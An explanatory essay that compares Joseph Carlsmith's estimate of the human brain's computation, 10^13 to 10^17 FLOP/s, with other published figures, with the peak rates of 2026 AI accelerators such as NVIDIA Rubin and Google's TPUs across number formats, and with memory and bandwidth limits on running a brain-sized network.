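# Comparing brain FLOP/s estimates with AI chips and the inference costs of language models

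## The brain estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and what it claims

For several decades, researchers have tried to measure the human brain's capacity in arithmetic operations per second, a unit engineers use for computers. Such a figure can help estimate how many computer chips would match a brain, how the computation behind a language model's answer compares with that behind a person's, and what an AI system with human abilities might cost to run. The published figures differ enormously, partly because researchers were answering different questions.

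In a prominent report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) finds it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) is enough to match the brain on any cognitive task, given the right software. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate to help forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had used older estimates for the same purpose, and Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was using his at the time.

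### Operations, neurons and spikes

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP measures an amount of computation, much as kilometres measure distance. FLOP/s measures a rate, like kilometres per hour. A machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for ten seconds performs 10^15 FLOP. (The spelling "FLOPS", common in print, can stand for either, and it pays to check which one a writer means.)

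AI systems use computation at two stages. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the system on examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. During inference, the finished system does its job. Training takes far more computation than any single use. For example, Carlsmith notes that an image classifier called ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The brain range refers to inference, meaning the computation needed to run a system that already has an adult's abilities, including the ability to learn new skills. It excludes whatever it would take to create that system.

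The brain has about 86 billion neurons by a careful count, which Carlsmith rounds to 100 billion, the nearest power of ten. A neuron receives signals mostly through branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called the axon, which splits at its far end to reach other cells. The contact point between two neurons is called a synapse. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down the axon to its synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this change depends on the strength of the synapse, which neuroscientists call its weight. They often treat these weights as the main thing that changes when a brain learns.

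Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". This is the event that his estimate counts.

### Deriving the range

Carlsmith considers four ways of getting from brains to FLOP/s and puts most weight on the one he calls the mechanistic method. This method estimates how much computation would be needed to run a model of the brain's signalling that is just detailed enough to reproduce what the brain can do. Processes inside a cell matter to a task only if they change the signals the cell passes to others, so the model can summarise or omit the rest. The core of the estimate is the number of synapses multiplied by the rate at which spikes arrive at each synapse and the number of FLOP needed for each arrival.

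The first number is uncertain because synapses are hard to count. They are a few hundred nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. With 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

Carlsmith's second number, the average firing rate, is lower than in many earlier estimates. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and a number of older estimates use roughly that rate as the average. Recordings from living brains mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may overstate the average, since the usual recording methods tend to pick up the most active cells. The strongest argument for a low rate is a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie of how much spiking the brain's energy supply could support. He got an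 average of 0.16 spikes per second for neurons in the cortex, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith relies on this calculation and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying that by the synapse count gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

The third number, the FLOP per spike through synapse, is the least certain. The low end is 1, because a spike either arrives or does not, so the model only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, without multiplying. The high end is 100, which is an allowance rather than a measurement. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had estimated 40 FLOP for a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith's 100 covers this and leaves room for complications he might have missed.

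Put together, the two ends are:

- Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

The low and high ends of the brain estimate differ by four orders of magnitude. The range in synapse count accounts for one of these, the range in firing rate for another, and the range in FLOP per spike for the remaining two. The estimate reaches 10^17 FLOP/s only if all three factors are at their maximum. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^15 FLOP/s.

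The operations can be fairly imprecise. The estimates Carlsmith reviews put the information in a synapse's strength at around 5 bits or fewer in most cases, and the useful resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers. Chips run much faster on numbers with fewer bits, so this guess affects any comparison with hardware.

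Besides simulating synapses, a model has to work out when each neuron fires. This can take as much computation as the synapses do, even though each neuron has thousands of them, because the model processes a synapse only when a spike comes through but may have to recalculate each neuron's state every millisecond or so regardless. A simple threshold function, of the kind artificial neural networks use, takes 1 FLOP per calculation, or 100 FLOP/s per neuron at one calculation every 10 milliseconds. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Across 10^11 neurons, that gives a range of about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as for the synapses. Including both therefore at most doubles the total, which is a negligible change when the estimates are rounded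 to the nearest power of ten. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary of the work, Carlsmith says he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider the Hodgkin–Huxley level of detail unnecessary.

That leaves learning and the brain's less familiar signals, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and activity in cells other than neurons. Carlsmith's best guess is that neither pushes the total out of the range. The standard learning method for artificial networks roughly doubles the compute needed to run them, and many of the changes that learning makes in the brain are slow or rare compared with spikes. The other signals also tend to be slower than spikes or less precisely targeted.

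These estimates could be too low. Learning and the computation inside dendrites would both require far more FLOP/s if a model had to update them every millisecond rather than only when spikes arrive. Finer neuron models could require even more. David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that this would imply about 2×10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain, but he does not treat this one result as strong evidence, since a smaller network might do the same job.

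The estimate could also be too high, and Carlsmith finds the arguments on this side stronger. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Evolution was constrained by space, energy and building materials, and could only modify existing designs. The method itself may also overestimate the computation required. Someone who applied it to a pocket calculator, by counting the computation needed to simulate every transistor, would conclude that adding two numbers takes an immense amount of computation.

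### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith's range estimates how much computation would be enough to match what the brain can do, although people often quote it as the amount the brain "does". He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river that only one known bridge crosses. Studying the old bridge might make the builder confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but it would not show whether a cleverer design could use far fewer. And if the old bridge is steel, the question of how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear meaning until the builder specifies what they want to know.

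The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computation is probably enough to do the brain's tasks. It doesn't set a minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may differ from the brain's way. It also doesn't assume that the brain performs anything like floating point arithmetic. Carlsmith finds that "equivalence" to the brain might mean the FLOP/s needed to do the same tasks by any method, in a brain-like way, or with a system that engineers could realistically find. It might also rest on an analogy with how people rate the power of ordinary computers. Each meaning would require a different calculation.

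The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s reflects uncertainty about how much detail a working model of the brain would need, not differences between brains. Read literally, a range of estimates of sufficient compute is slightly odd, because if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, 10^17 is too.

"Enough" here means enough to turn the inputs a brain receives into outputs of the same quality in the same time. Carlsmith's examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and refereeing a *Nature* submission within a week. The estimate does not address whether a machine that did these things would be conscious.

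The estimate also assumes the right software, without which a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s would not match the human brain. Carlsmith uses "software" to mean both trained models and hand-written programs, and he warns repeatedly that the right software may be very hard to create.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These probabilities express his personal confidence, and they leave more uncertainty than the range might suggest. The chance that 10^15 falls short could still be nearly one half, and the second probability allows for budgets ten thousand times higher than the top of the mechanistic range.

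His other methods also inform these judgments, but he gives them less weight. Scaling up from the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second using Moravec's old estimate of what the retina does, and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s using recent neural networks that predict the retina's output. Another method sets an upper bound using Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Given that the brain runs on about 20 watts, Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that it can perform at most about 2×10^22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith thinks the FLOP/s needed to match the brain are unlikely to exceed bounds of this kind, though he does not consider the argument conclusive.

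Carlsmith also assumes that memory and communication are never the bottleneck, so the computer can store what it needs and move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. He makes this idealisation to isolate one quantity, and says that in practice FLOP/s are often not the limiting resource. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. So the fact that a V100, a graphics processor of the time that cost about $10,000, could reach 10^14 FLOP/s does not show that one V100 could have done a person's thinking.

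The reliability of the range depends partly on the neuroscience behind it, and Carlsmith does not overstate how solid that is. He trained in philosophy. He did not try to interview a representative sample of experts, and he suspects that those who talked to him leaned towards lower figures. Researchers have also struggled to simulate even small nervous systems. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when he wrote nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. He did not think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle, but the example shows that a map of connections leaves much about a nervous system unexplained.

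### Other figures in use

Converting computing power into "brains" gives a number inversely proportional to the FLOP/s assumed for one brain. A data centre that performs 10^20 FLOP/s equals a million brains at 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, ten thousand at 10^16, and 58 at 1.72×10^18. All three per-brain figures are in use.

Many of the older estimates use the same multiplication as Carlsmith with different inputs. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom multiplied 5×10^14 synapses by 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. As Carlsmith points out, such estimates differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, so a flaw in the shared method would undermine all of them. Rough agreement among a dozen of them would therefore be much weaker confirmation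 than it looks.

The figure of 10^14 FLOP/s comes from less cautious choices within Carlsmith's framework, namely at most 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and 1 FLOP per spike. People who favour it as an upper bound argue that a program that carried out the brain's methods directly would need much less computation than one that imitated its neurons. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on someone knowing what the brain's methods are and being able to program them efficiently.

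*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a higher figure, 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, to convert the machine computation that a civilisation's energy supply could support into a number of brains. This is the central value of a range from 10^15 to 10^17, depending on what one counts. Counting only spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, which is also the top of Carlsmith's range for the same events at 1 FLOP each. Adding the processing in dendrites, and then slower chemical signals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, raises the figure. By Sharma's figures, all the energy humanity now uses could power computers performing 2×10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brain-equivalents. Dividing by 10^15 instead would give twenty billion. Sharma expects such brain counts to be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and offers them as a yardstick without claiming that 10^16 FLOP/s would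 reproduce a mind.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put the brain's computing power higher still, at 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s, based on a model in which neurons work in small spherical groups. They multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike (about one for each synapse whose input the neuron adds up) and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. The estimate is so high mainly because of the spike rate, which is the fastest a neuron could conceivably fire, given the pause it needs after each spike, and which they apply to every neuron. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same formula gives 8.6×10^12 to 8.6×10^14 FLOP/s, almost exactly his count of spikes through synapses. Ma and Guo's result is best read as a theoretical peak that, on Lennie's energy figures, no brain could come near.

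The abstract of the same paper gives a larger number, 6.24 exaFLOP/s, from a second method that converts the brain's memory capacity into operations. This estimate deserves less weight because its memory capacity figure depends on the assumption that neurons can distinguish moments as short as the Planck time, about 5×10^-44 seconds, while spikes last on the order of a millisecond.

Some published figures are far larger than any of these because they are for copying the brain, not just matching its performance. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neuron populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly expected the necessary level to fall between 10^18 and 10^25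 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop are hardly a random sample. Emulation is also a more demanding goal, because it has to preserve how a particular brain works, and a machine that only has to do the same tasks can ignore most of that.

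## How many chips the brain range amounts to

Dividing the range of brain FLOP/s estimates by a chip's FLOP/s gives the equivalent number of chips. The result depends on the chip rate used, because makers publish several for each chip. For Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip, the highest published rate is about 1,500 times the lowest.

Rubin is an accelerator, a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. NVIDIA calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they developed from chips that drew images for video games. Google designs its own and calls them TPUs (tensor processing units). The fastest accelerators now reach tens of petaFLOP/s. One petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, the midpoint of the brain range.

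### What a peak rate counts

Peak throughput is the rate a chip would reach if it used every arithmetic unit on every clock cycle. Real programs fall short of this rate, often by a lot.

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. An accelerator does one multiplication and one addition in a single step, called a multiply-add, which chip makers count as two operations. NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, has 640 matrix units that each complete 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, at 1.53 billion cycles per second. Its peak is therefore 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53×10^9, or about 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s.

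This way of counting doesn't quite match the low end of Carlsmith's brain estimate, which allows one addition per spike through a synapse and no multiplication. A matrix unit takes a whole multiply-add step to do that addition, so it does one useful operation where the specification counts two. The low-end chip counts below should arguably be twice as high.

The rate also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 bits (FP64), and an ordinary floating point number has 32 (FP32). Neural networks still work with much less precise arithmetic, so accelerators also offer 16-bit formats such as BF16, 8-bit formats (FP8) and 4-bit formats (FP4). With fewer bits, the multiplying circuits are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and each number takes less time to move. In NVIDIA's version of FP4, NVFP4, a stored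 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, although each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor that multiplies them all.

Finally, some rates assume sparsity. Multiplying by zero contributes nothing to a sum, so a chip that can skip zeros finishes sooner, and makers count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. NVIDIA's scheme, introduced in 2020, requires two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero and doubles the nominal rate. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, its leading chip of 2022, lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s (1.979×10^15 FLOP/s) at BF16, with a footnote marking this as the rate with sparsity. The dense rate, which assumes nothing about zeros, is half that. For most networks, 10^15 FLOP/s therefore takes a whole H100, but a reader who misses the footnote would conclude that it takes half of one.

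### The V100 and Fugaku

When Carlsmith published his range in 2020, he compared it with two machines of the time. The V100 performed about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world, performed about 4×10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. He noted that the estimates he found most plausible fell within the range such machines covered.

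The low end of the range is equivalent to a tenth of a V100, the midpoint to ten V100s (about $100,000 of hardware), and the high end to a thousand (about $10 million). The Fugaku supercomputer has four times the computing power of the high end.

By these figures, a dollar bought 25 times as many FLOP/s in a V100 as in Fugaku. Some of this gap arises because Fugaku's $1 billion was a six-year budget that also paid for developing the technology. Most of it comes from the number format. The V100's 10^14 FLOP/s is a 16-bit rate, while Fugaku's 4×10^17 is roughly its score on a standard test in 64-bit arithmetic. A V100 peaks at about 7.8×10^12 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, which narrows the gap to a factor of two. That 64-bit rate is also slightly below the bottom of the brain range, while the V100's 16-bit rate is ten times the bottom of the range.

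### The chips of 2026

The table below shows how many chips, running at their peak rates, would match three points in the brain range. It covers newer chips, with the V100 for comparison. The GB200 combines two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with a CPU, and its figures are for one GPU.

| Chip | Format | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | Chips for 10^13 FLOP/s | Chips for 10^15 FLOP/s | Chips for 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
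| V100 | 16-bit, dense | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| H100 | BF16, dense | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 101 |
| H100 | FP8, dense | 1.98 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 51 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | FP4, dense | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Rubin | FP4, sparse | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Rubin | FP4, dense | 35 | 0.0003 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
| Rubin | FP8, dense | 17.5 | 0.0006 | 0.057 | 5.7 |
| Rubin | BF16, dense | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 25 |
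| Ironwood TPU | FP8 | 4.6 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 22 |
| TPU 8t | FP4 | 12.6 | 0.0008 | 0.079 | 7.9 |
| TPU 8i | FP4 or FP8 | 10.1 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 9.9 |

The fractions account only for arithmetic. A fiftieth of a Rubin chip could match a brain estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s, but it may not have enough memory to run one.

NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin is 50 petaFLOP/s at FP4. At that rate, 10^15 FLOP/s would take a fiftieth of a chip and 10^17 would take two chips. At BF16 the chip's peak is 4 petaFLOP/s, so 10^15 would take a quarter of a chip and 10^17 would take 25 chips.

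The right FP4 rate for this comparison is 35 petaFLOP/s, which NVIDIA lists for training. NVIDIA also lists 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, which is what the brain range refers to, but marks that rate as sparse in a footnote. The 35 is dense, as are the FP8 and BF16 rates. At the dense rate, the top of the brain range takes 2.9 chips instead of two.

Mixing sparse and dense rates also exaggerates the gains between chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s as five times the rate of Blackwell GB200, and its 35 petaFLOP/s as 3.5 times. Both ratios imply 10 petaFLOP/s for a Blackwell GPU, which is its dense rate. The fivefold gain therefore compares Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense rate, and the gain between dense rates is 3.5 times.

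From the V100 to Rubin, the headline rate rose 500-fold, from 10^14 to 5×10^16 FLOP/s. The gain at 16 bits was 40-fold. Moving from 16 bits to 4 contributed another factor of almost nine, and sparsity contributed the remaining 1.4. Rubin's 32-bit rate, 130 teraFLOP/s, is barely above the V100's 16-bit rate from nine years earlier. With standard 32-bit operations, it would take about eight Rubins to reach 10^15 FLOP/s and 770 to reach 10^17.

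Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give peak FP4 rates of 12.6 petaFLOP/s for Google's TPU 8t, designed mainly for training, and 10.1 petaFLOP/s for its TPU 8i, designed mainly for running finished models. They give no rates for other formats and do not specify whether the FP4 rates are dense or sparse. However, they write that native FP4 doubles the throughput of TPU 8t's matrix units, which suggests that the chip reaches about 6.3 petaFLOP/s at FP8 and that 10^17 FLOP/s would take about 16 chips.

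It is unclear whether the TPU 8i figure is for FP4 or FP8. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6×10^18 FLOP/s at FP8 for a group of 1,152 chips, or 10.1 petaFLOP/s each, but Google's engineers give that same per-chip figure for FP4. If heise online has the format right, TPU 8i is faster than TPU 8t at FP8, and ten TPU 8i chips reach the top of the brain range without using 4-bit numbers.

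The amount of silicon in a "chip" varies. A Rubin GPU is two large pieces of silicon in one package, whereas TPU 8t does its computing on one. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* puts NVIDIA's and AMD's latest accelerators ahead of Google's by roughly three to one in raw compute, using 35 dense petaFLOP/s for Rubin and 40 petaFLOP/s for AMD's MI455X. Reaching 10^17 FLOP/s would take two and a half MI455Xs. Per piece of computing silicon, Rubin's lead over TPU 8t falls to 1.4 to one.

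### Which of these chips are available

Customers already have Rubin chips, which NVIDIA sells mostly in racks of 72. Its product page describes the racks as in full production and shipping. A Korean news report, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), quotes NVIDIA vice-president Ian Buck as saying on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. That is about 72,000 GPUs a month.

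Google's new chips are less far along, at least for outside customers. When Google introduced TPU 8t and TPU 8i in April 2026, Vahdat wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both would be generally available later that year. In November Google announced two more versions, including TPU 8i Max, which has double the compute of TPU 8i. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still lists all four as "Coming soon".

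The newest TPU on general sale is the previous generation, Ironwood. Google rates a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips at 42.5×10^18 FLOP/s in FP8, or 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip. Someone renting TPUs today would therefore need about 22 chips for 10^17 FLOP/s, compared with eight of the announced TPU 8t. More than half of that improvement comes from the difference in number format. Vahdat advertises a TPU 8t group as having nearly three times the compute of an Ironwood group, but in FP8 it would have about 1.4 times as much.

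### Which format is fair for a synapse

If the comparison should match the brain's precision, the brain's low-precision signals favour the faster formats. A synapse's strength holds about 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 levels. FP4 offers only eight, counting zero, because one of its four bits records whether the number is positive or negative, and a synapse rarely switches between exciting and inhibiting. The shared scaling factor helps when one group of synapses is much stronger than another, but it doesn't add levels within a group. FP4 is therefore probably a little too coarse for a synapse that carries 5 bits, but FP8 is ample. The neuron's voltage, which seems to need 6 or 7 bits, is less of a problem because accelerators usually keep the running total of a sum in a wider format than the numbers they multiply.

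FP8 therefore looks like the best match to the biology, in line with Carlsmith's guess. At FP8, the low end of the brain range equals about 1/1,750 of a Rubin chip, the midpoint about 1/17 of a chip, and the high end just under six chips.

There is still a reasonable case for FP4, because software that matches the brain need not store anything resembling a synapse. On this view, the fair format is whichever one a capable AI system can run in. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 maintains accuracy for large models. They work for the company selling the chip, but NVIDIA has also designed its chips to run fastest with 4-bit numbers, which would make little sense if its customers couldn't use them.

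Learning, however, needs more precision. If a weight has only eight possible strengths, a small adjustment rounds to no change, and many small adjustments in the same direction can all be lost. For this reason, engineers who train networks in low-precision formats usually keep a higher-precision copy of the weights. The brain range covers a system that can keep learning, so some of its operations, though perhaps only a small share, would need 16 or 32 bits.

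Detailed models of how a neuron fires would need many more chips. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations alone bring the estimate to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Because they are not matrix multiplications, a chip would have to solve them on its general-purpose units, probably at 32 bits. At Rubin's FP32 rate, that would take about 770 chips rather than three or six. The FP4 and FP8 figures near the top of the range are reasonable only if a model can do without this level of detail.

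The brain estimate also assumes that operations on zeros are skipped, and it skips a far larger share of them than NVIDIA's sparse mode does. At one spike per second, a model that advances in millisecond steps has no spike to process at a given synapse in 999 steps out of 1,000, and Carlsmith's method counts only the remaining step. A matrix unit would compute all of them. With 10^15 synapses, 1,000 steps per second and two operations per step, it would need 2×10^18 FLOP/s, which is twenty times the top of the brain range and about 114 Rubins at FP8. NVIDIA's sparse mode would not help much, because it requires the zeros to be in the weights, and a spiking network's zeros are mostly in the inputs. These chips are therefore a poor fit for a literal simulation of spiking neurons, and the small numbers in the table make more sense for an artificial network that does the brain's tasks in a way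 that makes full use of matrix units.

### The format against the brain range

For systems of that kind, the choice of number format changes the chip count by about one order of magnitude. On Rubin, going from dense FP4 to BF16 multiplies the count by almost nine, and going from sparse FP4 to BF16 multiplies it by 12.5. Going from the bottom of the brain range to the top multiplies it by 10,000. Changing the estimate for a spike through a synapse from 1 FLOP to 100 alone makes more difference than switching from FP4 to BF16.

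Other estimates also give very different chip counts. Sharma's 10^16 FLOP/s per brain is a little over half a Rubin at FP8, while the top of Ma and Guo's range is about 98 Rubins. Carlsmith gives up to a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. That is more than 57,000 Rubins at FP8, compared with 40,000 in the example of a large data centre on NVIDIA's specification page. At FP4, the same data centre would have 1.4×10^21 FLOP/s, slightly above that threshold.

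## Memory and bandwidth as limits on running a brain-sized network

Three NVIDIA Rubin chips can perform 10^17 operations a second at FP4, but together they have less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store 10^15 synapses at one byte each. A chip must fetch a network's weights from memory before it can compute with them, so running the network requires enough memory to hold the weights and enough bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes (TB) per second.

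The range of brain FLOP/s estimates doesn't account for memory or bandwidth limits. Adam Marblestone, one of Carlsmith's technical advisers, told him that ordinary computer architecture might add a significant overhead, because the brain stores long-term memories in the same place it computes. For example, a synapse both stores a weight and applies it.

### Computing time and data-moving time

An accelerator can fetch the next weights while it computes with the current ones. A step therefore takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs:

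step time = the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

Take a network of 10^11 weights at one byte each, which fits on one Rubin. To process a single input, the chip uses each weight in one multiply-add, or two operations. At FP8 the two times are:

- Computing: 2×10^11 FLOP ÷ 1.75×10^16 FLOP/s = 0.011 milliseconds
- Moving data: 10^11 bytes ÷ 2.2×10^13 bytes per second = 4.5 milliseconds

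The step takes 4.5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth would be no faster.

The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip collects inputs from many users, reads each weight once and applies it to all of them. With 400 users in the example, the computing also takes about 4.5 milliseconds, so the chip serves all 400 in roughly the time it would need for one.

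Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for computing power, estimates that an H100 must run up to 1,000 copies in parallel to reach full efficiency. He points out that memory limits this, because users can share a model's weights but each user also needs some private memory, which in a language model holds a record of the conversation so far. If the weights take up 1 TB and each conversation takes up another 1 TB, then 1,000 conversations need 1,000 TB of private memory. The chip also has to read each user's private data separately at every step. In the Rubin example, storing the weights leaves 188 GB, or less than half a gigabyte for each of 400 users.

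A chip can also reuse a weight across different parts of an image, or across the words of a text that is already complete. Language model training reuses weights across words, which is why it can run near full efficiency. A network can't reuse weights this way across steps of thought when each step depends on the result of the last.

The essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* contrasts this with the brain, which works without sharing its synapses with other brains. The imbalance in today's chips favours companies with enough users to fill large batches. How far a few companies dominate the market for running AI might therefore partly depend on whether engineers can remove that imbalance cheaply.

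### Storing the synapses

If a brain-sized network stores one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses need 100 TB of memory and 10^15 need 1,000 TB. At 288 GB per chip, that takes about 350 to 3,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, or 5 to 49 of its 72-chip racks. The arithmetic needs at most three Rubin chips at FP4 or six at FP8.

Using 4 bits per synapse would halve the storage, but a literal model of the brain also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits. Storing every synapse's target in full would take almost six bytes per synapse, though the addresses could be shorter where connections are mostly local. The 10,000 TB that Izhikevich lacked for his simulation would be ten bytes for each of 10^15 synapses.

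A computer engineer who works on inference chips did a similar calculation in an online discussion of brain-scale computing. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 1,000 steps a second to get 6.8×10^16 operations per second, which 17 H100s could supply at their sparse 8-bit peak. He raised this to 48 cards to allow for inefficiency. But his network needed 68 TB of memory and 48 cards have less than 4 TB, so he increased the estimate 20-fold, to 960 cards.

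### Moving the synaptic weights

The bandwidth requirement is smaller, provided the program reads a synapse's weight only when a spike arrives there. If each read takes one byte, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second require 10^13 to 10^15 bytes per second. One Rubin could supply the low end with about half its bandwidth, and the high end would take about 45 Rubins.

| What the chips must supply | Rubins, low end | Rubins, high end |
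|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at FP8 (10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s) | 0.0006 | 5.7 |
| Bandwidth (10^13 to 10^15 bytes per second) | 0.45 | 45 |
| Storage (100 to 1,000 TB) | 347 | 3,472 |

A brain-sized network requires more chips for memory bandwidth than for arithmetic, and the gap depends on how many FLOP each spike requires. At 1 FLOP per spike, bandwidth requires about 800 times as many chips as arithmetic does. At 100 FLOP per spike, it requires only eight times as many, because the chip does more arithmetic with each byte it fetches.

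If every synapse needs its own byte, storage is the tightest limit, and enough chips to store all the synapses also have plenty of bandwidth. A Rubin chip can read its entire memory in 13 milliseconds, or 76 times a second, while an average synapse receives at most one spike a second. Bandwidth falls short if the program reads every weight at every step, as a plain matrix multiplication does. At one step per millisecond, that requires 1,000 full reads a second, about 13 times the rate the chips can reach.

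### Would one gaming card be enough?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that memory and bandwidth limits may not matter much. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumed that researchers already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient.

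His argument starts from an upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith's method gives with low inputs and which is close to the RTX 4090's 8.3×10^13. He thinks 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are better guesses than 10^15 and 1. He calls the bound very conservative because he expects a program that used the brain's methods directly to need perhaps 100 times less computation. He admits that he doesn't justify that factor.

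A critic in the comments, almost certainly Cannell (the post attributes the same argument to him), accepted the figure of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second but not the conclusion. An RTX 4090 reaches its highest rates only on dense matrices, and the brain's connections are sparse. If a program filled in the missing connections with zeros, it would have to process about 10^15 synapses 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. Skipping the zeros would avoid the extra computation, but the program would then have to fetch about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. The card can move only 10^12 bytes per second, so by this estimate one brain needs 100 cards.

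The critic's figure is too low if the network has to hold 10^14 separate one-byte weights. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so storing them would take about 4,200 cards.

Byrnes replied that a program only has to store what the brain has learned, not its synapses, and he guessed that this came to 10 GB or less. Engineers could probably compress GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to about 100 GB, and he guessed that it held 100 times more information about words, facts and gossip than any person does. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 GB. He thought at least a tenth of the cortex stored such knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold at most about 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB. An RTX 4090 could read that much data 100 times a second.

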